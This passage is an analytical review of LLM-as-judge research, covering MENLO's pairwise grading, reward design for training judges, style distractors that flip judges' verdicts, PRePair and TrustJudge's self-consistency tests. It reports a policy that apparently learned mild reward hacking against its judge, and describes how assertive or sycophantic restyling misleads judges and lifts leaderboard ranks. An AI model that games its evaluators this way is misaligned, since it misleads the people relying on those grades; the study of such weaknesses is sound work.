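*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) changed only what the judge saw, whereas the main comparison in J1 also changed what the judge had to output. The judges in *MENLO* graded answers from 1 to 5, either one at a time or two in the same prompt, and never had to choose between them. Judges of every kind tested did better when they saw both answers, though the human raters who supplied the correct grades had also seen both.

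### What the human raters graded

MENLO, short for "Multilingual Evaluation of Native-Like Output", is a dataset for testing whether a chatbot writes as a native speaker would. It has 6,423 prompts with two answers each, in 47 language varieties. Mexican and European Spanish count separately, as do Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters. The team wrote prompt templates in English with blanks for details such as a country or a holiday. Native speakers then translated the templates and filled in the blanks. The models that wrote the answers included GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5.

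Each prompt tests one of four dimensions and comes with a rubric for that dimension. The last column shows agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Dimension | What the raters assessed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether the answer is coherent, clear and grammatical | 0.82 |
| Tone | Whether it is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | 0.86 |
| Localized tone | Whether its expressions and manners suit the place | 0.83 |
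| Localized factuality | Whether it is accurate, complete and informed about the place | 0.84 |

A high grade doesn't mean an answer is good in every respect. One Danish prompt asks how to read tiny notes on one's wrist during an exam. The answer that declines to help with cheating got a 2, and the one that offers tips got a 4.

At least three raters graded each pair. They saw both answers in random order and could give them equal grades. Overall agreement (alpha) was 0.84, which is high for such subjective qualities. But Whitehouse and colleagues also report that two raters' grades for the same answer were within one point only 80% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with that alpha. If a fifth of the differences are two points or more, the average squared difference is at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With the reported standard deviation of 1.20, the average for grades paired at random would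 be about 2 × 1.20² = 2.88. If alpha treats the grades as evenly spaced, it could then be at most 1 − 0.8/2.88 ≈ 0.72.

### Untrained judges

Whitehouse and colleagues tested eight general models on 1,766 pairs, using two measures. Macro-F1 over the five grades gives rare grades as much weight as common ones. Preference accuracy is how often the win, loss or tie implied by the judge's two grades matches the one implied by the human grades.

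| Judge | Grades, one at a time (macro-F1) | Grades, side by side (macro-F1) | Preferences, one at a time (%) | Preferences, side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 35.5 | 40.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.5 | 37.5 | 42.2 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.3 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.6 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 56.3 |
| o3 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 45.1 | 58.7 |
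| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 | 41.7 | 59.2 |
| Average | 26.5 | 35.9 | 41.5 | 56.8 |

Every judge improved on both measures. For GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in preference accuracy runs from 14.6 to 20.4 points. The intervals for Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout are also far from zero, though some of the gains reported with them don't match the main results. For example, Qwen3-4B's gain in preference accuracy is 20.6 points in one place and 16.6 in the other.

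Ties could account for much of the gain in preference accuracy from scoring answers side by side. A tie counts as an error if the raters saw a difference, and Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how often this happened. GPT-4.1 got 58.3% of the pairs wrong when scoring answers one at a time. If all of those errors were ties, picking a winner at random for each would add about 29 points, more than the whole gap between the two formats.

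Agreement with the human grades is better evidence, because it doesn't count ties as errors. On average, the judges matched the human grade exactly for 35.9% of answers when scoring them one at a time and 40.2% when scoring them side by side. This gain is real but much smaller, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. Macro-F1 rose by more, probably because the judges used the rarer grades more often when they could compare two answers.

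The results also depend on the dimension. These figures are averages over the eight judges, calculated from the published results.

| Dimension | Exact grades, one at a time (%) | Exact grades, side by side (%) | Preferences, one at a time (%) | Preferences, side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 38.2 | 43.6 | 38.6 | 56.2 |
| Tone | 40.0 | 43.7 | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| Localized tone | 35.9 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 61.6 |
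| Localized factuality | 27.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 39.5 |

Seeing a second answer didn't help the judges grade localized factuality correctly. The second answer may also be wrong, so it won't make up for a fact the judge lacks, such as which bus runs from Tel Aviv's airport to the city center. Preference accuracy still rose by 11 points, as one would expect if the judges gave fewer ties without grading any better.

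### A second answer, graded examples or a rubric

A second answer might help simply by giving the judge something to measure against. Whitehouse and colleagues tested another way of doing this by giving the judges that scored one answer at a time three examples with their correct grades: one poor, one middling and one good. Average macro-F1 rose from 26.5 to 30.6, but preference accuracy hardly moved, from 41.5% to 41.7%. Showing the judges an ungraded second answer instead improved both measures more. The graded examples seem to have helped the judges use the scale, but not tell apart two answers to the same prompt.

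MENLO also tested the judges without rubrics, giving them only the names of the five grades. Macro-F1 fell by an average of 4.3 points when the judges scored answers one at a time, but by only 0.7 when they scored them side by side. All eight models graded better side by side without a rubric than one at a time with one.

### Training the judges

Whitehouse and colleagues then trained two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, on about 4,700 pairs. In supervised training, the models learned to output the human grades directly, with no written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their reasoning first, and GRPO rewarded the grades that followed:

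reward = points for A's grade + points for B's grade + order bonus − penalties

The judge earns 1 point for a grade that matches the human grade and 0.5 for a grade that is off by one. It earns an order bonus of 1 point if its grades rank the two answers the same way the human grades do, including ties. It loses 1 point for a missing grade and 0.2 for a formatting error. Suppose the human grades are 4 for A and 3 for B.

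| Judge's grades for A and B | Points for A | Points for B | Order bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The bonus gives the judge a higher reward for grading the answers 5 and 4, which puts them in the right order, than for grading both 4. Without it, grading both 4 would receive the higher reward.

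In tests on Qwen3-4B, rewarding only exact grades gave a preference accuracy of 58.3%. Adding the half points for near misses lowered it to 51.5%, probably because an unsure judge then tends to give both answers a safe middle grade, which produces a tie. Adding the order bonus instead raised it to 60.5%. The full reward gave 60.0% and the best macro-F1, 39.4 compared with 37.1 for exact grades alone.

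The next table gives macro-F1 for the grades, followed by preference accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, one at a time | Qwen3-4B, side by side | Llama 4 Scout, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 / 40.5 | 35.5 / 57.1 | 36.1 / 56.3 |
| Supervised | 30.3 / 41.2 | 33.4 / 53.7 | 44.2 / 60.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.9 / 39.9 | 39.4 / 60.0 | 45.6 / 62.6 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | – | 39.3 / 58.8 | 45.8 / 61.1 |

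Reinforcement learning beat supervised training for both models, but only the judges trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3-4B is built to reason before answering, and supervised training without reasoning made its side-by-side judgments worse than they were before training. For Scout, which is not a reasoning model, supervised training already produced most of the improvement in grades.

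Training didn't close the gap between the formats. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B was 20 points better at judging preferences when it saw the two answers side by side than when it scored them one at a time. In J1, the two formats were about equally accurate once ties and flips got half credit. But J1's scoring judge could use decimals and was rewarded for putting the two answers in the right order. MENLO's one-at-a-time judge could give only five whole-number grades, and Whitehouse and colleagues don't say whether its reward included the bonus for ordering the answers correctly.

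Training a Qwen3-4B judge only in English worked less well than training it in all the languages. The English-only judge scored 56.5% on preferences across the 47 language varieties, slightly below the untrained model.

### How close the judges came to human raters

The best of the trained judges did better than GPT-4.1, the strongest untrained judge. Whitehouse and colleagues describe these judges' agreement with people as comparable to that of human annotators, based on Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.90 for the Scout judge trained with both methods and 0.84 among the annotators.

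The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the alpha calculation probably includes the raters' agreement with one another. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer at a time, has an alpha of 0.79, although it matched the human grade on only 31% of answers. A judge that is off by at least a point on the other 69% could hardly agree so well with the final human grades alone. The same Scout judge matched the human grade on 51% of answers and got 61% of preferences right. Whitehouse and colleagues don't give these two figures for a human rater, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

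### Using a judge to improve another model

Whitehouse and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to write better answers, using grades from the Qwen3-4B judge that had been trained with reinforcement learning. They left out localized factuality, where the judge was weak. For each prompt, this copy wrote eight answers, the judge graded them in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average grade across its pairings.

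MENLO then compared the policy's answers before and after training. Three other judges graded the answers in all 47 varieties, and human raters graded them in ten of the more widely used languages.

| Grader | Languages | Trained model wins (%) | Trained model loses (%) | Average grade before | Average grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout judge, trained | 47 | 63.9 | 9.2 | 3.01 | 3.79 |
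| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5 | 21.9 | 3.44 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9 | 11.3 | 3.21 | 4.37 |
| Scout judge, trained | 10 | 69.7 | 9.6 | 3.36 | 4.22 |
| Human raters | 10 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 3.31 | 3.67 |

The human raters confirmed that the model had improved, but by less than half as much as the Scout judge found in the same languages. The raters preferred the old answer in 35% of pairs, while the judge preferred it in 10%. The judge and the raters gave the old answers similar average scores, 3.36 and 3.31, so almost all of their disagreement is about the new ones. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges reward an exaggerated version of native style. Training against one judge may have taught the policy to write in ways that other judges also overrate, which would be mild reward hacking.

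The MENLO experiment didn't include a policy trained with a one-at-a-time judge, so it shows that side-by-side grades can work as a reward, but not that they work better than one-at-a-time grades.

### Seeing a second answer or making a choice

The judges in MENLO did better when they scored two answers side by side. None of them had to name a winner, so being asked for a choice can't explain the improvement. In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues found that asking for a choice instead of two scores made little difference. Together, the two experiments suggest that judges benefit mainly from seeing a second answer. However, the MENLO prompt for two answers also tells the judge to compare them before grading, and a judge that saw both but was told to grade each on its own merits might do less well.

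The human grades are a bigger problem. Because the raters saw both answers, they may have given an answer a 4 next to an excellent one but a 5 next to a poor one. A judge given only one answer would then have to reproduce a grade that depends partly on the other. To measure how much of pairwise scoring's advantage comes from using the same format as the raters, Whitehouse and colleagues would have needed a second set of grades from people who saw one answer at a time.

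### Whether a score depends on the other answer

Using side-by-side grades with a fixed pass mark, or comparing them across prompts, requires an answer's grade to stay the same when the other answer changes. MENLO has only two answers per prompt, and Whitehouse and colleagues did not test whether an answer's grade changes when it is paired with a different one. Their reward calculation did pair the same answer with several others, but they report only how they averaged the grades, not how much the grades varied. They also don't report whether swapping the order of the two answers changes the grades.

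Two later experiments suggest that seeing other answers affects the grade a judge gives. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges grade the same answer from 1 to 5, with and without showing them six other responses to the question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four judges tended to give lower grades when the other responses were all correct and higher grades when they were all wrong, which is consistent with a contrast effect. Mistral-7B did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's grades hardly changed. The judges graded only one answer, and the prompt presented the others as a discussion among several people, so the effect may differ when a judge grades both answers.

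Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had models score several answers in one prompt, without written feedback. They used the scores to choose a preferred and a rejected answer, as developers do when making preference pairs. When they shuffled the answers, the chosen pair changed 88% of the time with an untrained Qwen3-4B and 49% of the time with GPT-5.4. Training Qwen3-4B to give each answer the same score in any order reduced its rate to 66%. These rates would probably be lower with only two answers, because there are fewer possible pairs.

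Frohmann and colleagues also used the same trained model to score answers both together and one at a time. Scoring them together helped most on answer sets from PPE, the benchmark used to test J1, but hurt on RM-Bench, where the errors are small. The advantage Whitehouse and colleagues found for fluency and tone may therefore not extend to tasks where the better answer differs by a single fact.

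## Distracted evaluation and PRePair: which format is misled by style

MENLO's judges graded more accurately when they saw a second answer, but it can also draw attention to differences that don't matter. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by changing an answer's style while trying to keep its content the same. Judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing answers and 9% when scoring each one separately. Part of that gap may only reflect how coarse the scores are. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *The Comparative Trap* that comparison is easier to mislead, although they also found it more accurate on ordinary answers.

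### Equal answers in different styles

A distractor is a feature of an answer that is irrelevant to the criterion the judge has to apply. Let q(y) be the quality of answer y on that criterion and R(y) the judge's evaluation of it. Adding a distractor f turns y into y_f. Tripathi and colleagues speak of "distracted evaluation" when

q(y_f) = q(y), but R(y_f) ≠ R(y).

In a more serious case, a worse answer with a distractor beats a better answer without one:

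q(low_f) < q(high), but R(low_f) > R(high).

They tested assertiveness, prolixity and sycophancy as distractors. In one example, a puzzle about bus passengers, the correct answer is 38 but a chatbot had answered 15. All three rewrites keep the wrong answer. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal," the prolix version begins "Upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated", and the sycophantic version thanks the user for an interesting problem. The prompt for the prolix version asked for dense, expert-sounding language rather than longer answers, so prolixity here is not a clean test of length.

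The first test used 400 prompts adapted from IFEval. Each combined a question with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, then rewrote them in each style. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, so the original and the rewrite should have been equally good.

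The judges were four open chat models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 in 3B and 72B versions. Tripathi and colleagues read the verdicts from next-token probabilities. For pairwise comparison, they combined the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" (a tie) over both orders of the answers. For absolute scoring, they calculated an expected score on a scale of 1 to 7.

Judges that compared the answers in pairs tended to favor the restyled ones. Assertiveness swayed the larger models most, while the smaller ones often favored wordy answers. Scoring gave both versions the same score in most cases, and comparison rarely produced a tie. Since expected scores hardly ever tie, the ties presumably come from rounding or from using the most likely score, but the paper doesn't specify which.

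The restyled answers weren't always as good as the originals, either. In one example, the rules forbid the words "yes" and "no". The assertive version calls the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart" and later uses "NO" again, yet the paper presents it as following the rules as well as the original does. A judge that gave both the same score would be wrong. One example can't show how common this is, but some of the ties may be mistakes.

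### Restyling the losing answer

The second test used six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini restyle the other one and ran the judge again. If the judge now preferred the restyled answer, they counted a flip. Each cell gives the flip rate in percent, first for scoring and then for comparison.

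| Judge | Assertiveness | Prolixity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 31.0 | 10.5 / 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 / 42.5 | 12.0 / 39.0 | 7.5 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 / 41.0 | 9.0 / 35.5 | 10.5 / 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 35.2 | 10.2 / 36.0 |

The larger judges were about as easy to mislead as the smaller ones. The three styles have little in common, yet their average flip rates are nearly identical, at about 35% in pairwise comparison and between 9% and 10% in absolute scoring. Much of the effect may therefore come from having o3-mini rewrite the answer at all. Tripathi and colleagues don't report results for a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how often rewriting alone changes the verdict. Some flips may also be reasonable, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a reader could fairly prefer a more polite or more confident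 answer.

### Robust or insensitive?

A scoring judge could have the same bias as a comparing judge and still flip its verdict less often. Suppose a judge would place two answers at 5.3 and 4.9 on a fine scale, and an assertive tone adds 0.5 to the second. The second answer now leads by 5.4 to 5.3, so a comparison flips. If the judge can give only whole numbers, both answers get a 5 before and after the change, so they stay tied.

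Ties would have to be very common to explain the whole gap on MT-Bench. A pair whose scores tie at the start has no losing answer to restyle, so it can't flip. If a share t of all pairs tied, and the 9% counts these pairs too, the flip rate among the rest would be 9% / (1 − t), which reaches 35% only when t is about 0.74. MT-Bench pairs include GPT-4 against the far weaker LLaMA-13B, so a tie rate that high is unlikely. If Tripathi and colleagues used expected scores here, as they describe, ties would explain almost none of the gap.

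Their test with worse answers is better evidence that scoring isn't merely insensitive to differences between answers. For each formatting prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three rules and others that broke one, two or three. To pass, a scoring judge has to give the better answer a higher score, so a judge that rarely separates answers would fail. With plain answers, the two large judges did well in both formats, especially when the worse answer broke several rules. When the worse answer was assertive and broke only one or two rules, comparison accuracy dropped sharply, while scoring accuracy hardly changed.

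Style could still have affected the scores. If breaking a rule lowers an answer's score by two points, an assertive tone that adds half a point won't change the ranking. The number of broken rules may also be unreliable. In the printed example, the answer that should break two rules has the required keyword and quotation marks, and seems to break only the rule about capitalized words.

The last experiment used the same kind of restyling to manipulate a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by each format, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive, and ranked them again. Pairwise comparison had put GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B lowest, and they climbed considerably. Absolute scoring had put GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 lowest, and they moved less. But the ranking by scores was poor to begin with, because GPT-4 was the strongest of the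 six chatbots.

Coarse scores can hide real differences as well as differences in style. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and asking it to compare them recovered some of the lost information. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models score and compare answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. The average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a 10-point scale, yet the judges often picked a clear winner. Yagubyan concludes that comparison exaggerates weak preferences. However, the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so the scale left little room to register a real difference.

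### Cyclic preferences

In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues report how often pairwise judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, a cycle that absolute scores can't produce. This happened in 10.8% of samples from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers, with Llama 3 8B as the judge, and in 7.6% with the 70B version. When the criterion was following instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

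Many cycles may come from verdicts that also depend on the order of the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked only at triples in which a judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. For every judge, at most 1.7% of these triples were cyclic. But this filter removed a lot of data, leaving fewer than 165 of 800 triples in the worst cases.

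Tripathi and colleagues also had the Llama 3 judges rank three answers at once. Replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, depending on the judge and on whether the replaced answer came first or last.

### The Comparative Trap

Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy instead of flips, so a judge got no credit for being insensitive. They used LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. One instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the other lists many uses of AI in several industries.

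They compared the results with those on two sets of ordinary answers: 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and the 358 chat pairs in RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: comparison | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparison | RewardBench chat: scores | RewardBench chat: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35 | 36.05 | 51.55 | 60.65 | 75.70 | 87.99 |
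| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 61.72 | 67.20 | 91.90 | 96.09 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 54.64 | 67.90 | 88.55 | 95.81 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 52.29 | 69.41 | 90.22 | 93.85 |

For four judges, scoring was more accurate on the adversarial pairs, while pairwise comparison was more accurate on the ordinary ones. A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was more accurate with scoring on both, by 12.8 points on the adversarial pairs and 12.6 points on MT-Bench.

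The MT-Bench results are hard to interpret because the judges gave whole-number scores, which often tie. On the other two sets, Jeong and colleagues used expected scores, so ties don't explain why absolute scoring did better on adversarial pairs or why pairwise comparison did better on RewardBench. This reversal is the best evidence that the better format depends on the answers being judged.

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-3.5 reached 36% when comparing answers, which means it was actively misled, and 52% when scoring them, which is barely better than chance. GPT-4's scoring was clearly better than chance, at 83%. The gap between the two formats was smallest for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, at six pairs.

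Two details of the method weaken the result. Every adversarial accuracy corresponds to a whole number of the 319 pairs, which suggests that the judges saw each pair in only one order, so position bias may have affected the comparisons. The gap also depended on the wording of the prompt. With paraphrased prompts, GPT-3.5 got 46.1% by scoring and 42.3% by comparison, which reduced the gap from 16 points to 4.

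Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge who sees both answers focuses on whatever differs most visibly, much as an interviewer may choose the more fluent of two candidates over the more skilled one. This does little harm on ordinary answers, where polish and quality usually go together.

### Explaining first doesn't fix comparison

Tripathi and colleagues left the study of judges that explain themselves before the verdict to future work, so their results may not apply to judges that write feedback. Jeong and colleagues did test such judges, and asking for an explanation first didn't solve the problem. It lowered the accuracy of pairwise comparison on adversarial pairs for four of six judges and raised it by less than two points for the other two.

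Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict and found that in 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose that answer.

PRePair, the proposed remedy, has the judge analyze each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other, and look for serious shortcomings. In a final call, the judge receives both analyses and chooses between the answers. Judging one pair takes three calls instead of one, but the analyses can be reused, so comparing every pair among 16 answers takes only 16 extra calls.

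As a control, Jeong and colleagues showed the judge both answers but had it write a separate analysis of each. The table gives percent accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Comparison | Explanation first | Separate analyses, both answers visible | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.05 | 31.66 | 37.62 | 54.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75 | 41.07 | 43.26 | 53.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.59 | 50.47 | 61.44 | 70.84 |
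| GPT-4o-mini | 68.03 | 63.01 | 68.65 | 78.06 |
| GPT-4 | 77.74 | 77.12 | 78.37 | 80.88 |
| GPT-4o | 85.89 | 83.07 | 86.21 | 86.21 |

PRePair beat the control for five of the six judges and tied with it for GPT-4o. Hiding the other answer during the analysis therefore accounts for much of the gain, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where writing separate analyses helped more. Jeong and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 24.48%, which corresponds to an average gain of 11.1 percentage points.

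On MT-Bench, PRePair lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 and raised it by less than 1 point for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. PRePair was still more accurate than absolute scoring for all four models.

Writing a list of criteria for the prompt before comparing the answers helped GPT-3.5 almost as much, raising its accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 53.9%. With both PRePair and the criteria, its accuracy reached 58.3%. A judge that sees both answers can thus be misled less by style if something directs it to the instruction.

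In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) independently tested PRePair with 25 open models as judges, showing them each pair in both orders. Of 15 ways to run a comparison, PRePair had the highest average accuracy, at 67.9%, compared with 66.2% for simply asking which answer is better. On LLMBar-Adversarial it raised accuracy from 53.5% to 61.8%, while asking for an explanation first made no difference. On InstruSum, a set of summaries written to specific requirements, it lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 63.8%. PRePair helped weaker judges most, and it ranked seventh when methods were compared by their best result with any model.

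### Length and formatting in newer judges

Judges released since then still differ widely in how much they favor length and formatting. Zarei and colleagues had four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner, and the winners were 13 to 14 words longer on average. When Zarei and colleagues held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage, since they can include more of the article, but the study didn't collect human preferences to test this.

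Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no preference for length. For all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench, including models released in early 2026, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 before they controlled length. The tasks differ, but values this close to zero are surprising even for unbiased judges, because an accurate judge's verdicts should reflect any link between length and quality in the answers. A raw correlation also can't distinguish a length bias from such a link.

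Formatting may be the larger problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures style bias, a preference for heavy markdown formatting, and reports scores from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction. It also finds that the preference for length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not work for another.

Zarei and colleagues and Norman and colleagues tested only comparison, so their results don't show whether scoring would reduce the preference for length.

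### Judges trained to write feedback

No published experiment seems to have run Tripathi and colleagues' flip test in both formats on a text judge trained to write feedback, such as Prometheus 2 or Auto-J. Auto-J can declare a tie when comparing answers, but *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that Prometheus 2 can't, so the test with equal answers would need changes to work on Prometheus 2.

Jeong and colleagues ran Prometheus-2-7B on the adversarial pairs in both formats. The types of pair differ in how the worse answer was produced, and the results are accuracies in percent.

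| Worse answer | Pairs | Scoring | Comparison | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a similar instruction from existing data | 134 | 43.28 | 32.84 | 35.82 |
| Responds to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 | 92 | 54.35 | 33.70 | 57.61 |
| GPT-4 wrote it to be unhelpful | 47 | 55.32 | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| People wrote it | 46 | 47.83 | 50.00 | 58.70 |
| All pairs | 319 | 48.90 | 39.19 | 48.59 |

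Scoring is almost 10 points more accurate than pairwise comparison overall, which fits the pattern in general chat models. It was misled less often, but its accuracy is still slightly below 50%, so it doesn't reliably find the better answer. All of the advantage comes from pairs in which the worse answer responds to a different instruction. J1's training pairs have a similar flaw, so J1 might do much better here, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test it.

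Training a model as a judge can make it easier to mislead. Liu and colleagues found that Prometheus-2-8x7B picked the right answer in only 37.3% of adversarial comparisons, compared with 58.9% for its base model, Mixtral-8x7B. But training raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points on MT-Bench and LLMBar's ordinary pairs. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the training answers to match particular scores, so the better answers were probably also more polished, and the judge could learn to rely on polish.

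Training can also have the opposite effect. OffsetBias is a pairwise judge built from Llama-3-8B with training data designed to counter such biases. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it got 79.9% of the adversarial pairs right, while its base model got 43.6%. An 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge can therefore get most of these pairs right if its training data includes similar ones.

The closest test of irrelevant features in both formats comes from speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of speech quality, including UniSRM and SQ-LLM, which can score or compare and give written reasons. When the researchers made a recording 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five judges that compared recordings favored the louder version, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference. SQ-LLM preferred the louder version when comparing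 but gave both versions the same score, while UniSRM scored the louder version slightly higher.

SQ-LLM's result is a direct example of scores concealing a preference. The hidden preference does no harm if a developer uses only the printed scores, but it could reappear if the developer calculates expected scores to break ties.

Irrelevant features could still affect the speech judges' scores. When actors read the same sentences in different emotional tones, the tone affected the scores of four out of five judges. The judges' written reasons rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so they were little help in finding such biases.

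Accuracy on adversarial pairs also mixes two kinds of failure, since style can mislead a judge or the judge can miss that an answer breaks the instruction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by taking pairs that a judge gets right, adding one of 12 irrelevant features, such as flattery or an invented citation, and checking whether the verdict changes. Running this test on the same feedback-writing judge in both formats, with expected scores so that ties don't hide small shifts, would show how much of scoring's advantage comes from resistance to style.

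## TrustJudge and related tests: when a judge contradicts itself

Tests with distractors work only if researchers know which answer is better, or that both are equally good. Developers can look for contradictions without human labels, because two verdicts from the same judge can conflict whatever the right answer is.

| Contradiction | Example |
|---|---|
| A score conflicts with a choice | The judge scores A at 3 and B at 4, then picks A when comparing them. |
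| Choices form a cycle | The judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. |
| A verdict changes on repetition | The judge compares A and B ten times with the same prompt, and picks A seven times and B three times. |

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a judge's scores conflict with its pairwise choices and how often those choices fail to fit a single ranking. Its definitions are broad. A judge counts as contradicting itself if it gives two answers the same score and then picks one, although that can be reasonable, or if it scores them differently and then calls them a tie.

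They also count it as a contradiction if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A sensible judge can produce this pattern. If A, B and C deserve 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0, and the judge treats any difference below 0.15 as a tie, then only A and C differ enough for the judge to pick a winner.

### How often scores and choices conflict

Wang and colleagues used the 80 MT-Bench questions and 500 harder ones from ArenaHard, a set of requests based on real users' queries. The answers came from models as strong as GPT-4o and as weak as Alpaca-13B. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders. If the verdict flipped when the order changed, it counted as a tie.

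The table gives the percentage of pairs on which scores and choices conflict, then the percentage of four-answer sets in which the choices don't fit a single ranking.

| Judge | Conflicts, whole-number scores | Conflicts, G-Eval scores | Conflicts, TrustJudge scores | Inconsistent sets, flips as ties | Inconsistent sets, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 | 32.42 | 8.07 |
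| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 | 20.26 | 3.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 | 7.23 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 | 11.70 | 2.83 |

A set of four answers contains four triples, and one bad triple makes the whole set inconsistent. For Llama-3.1-70B, 7.23% of these sets were inconsistent, which would correspond to about 1.9% of triples if violations were independent. For sets of five, which contain ten triples, the rate was 15.22%, and TrustJudge reduced it to 4.40%.

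Contradictions were more common when the judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Llama-3.1-70B's scores and choices then conflicted on 52.2% of pairs, and TrustJudge reduced this only to 41.5%. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 58.8% of pairs in the main test.

### Why coarse scores lose information

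In the earlier bread example, the judge printed a 4 for both answers, although their expected scores were 4.2 and 3.8. If it then picks A when comparing them, its choice conflicts with the tied scores.

TrustJudge therefore asks for a score from 1 to 100 and calculates the expected score. It first rescales the probabilities of the possible scores so that they add up to 1, because the judge also gives some probability to words that aren't scores. G-Eval skips this step, so an answer that deserves a 4 gets 3.6 if a tenth of the probability goes to other words.

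Most of TrustJudge's improvement comes from using expected scores, which G-Eval already did. TrustJudge's conflict rates are only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points below G-Eval's. For GPT-4o, rescaled expected scores on the 5-point scale reduced conflicts from 27.95% to 25.50%, and a 100-point scale alone reduced them to 24.01%.

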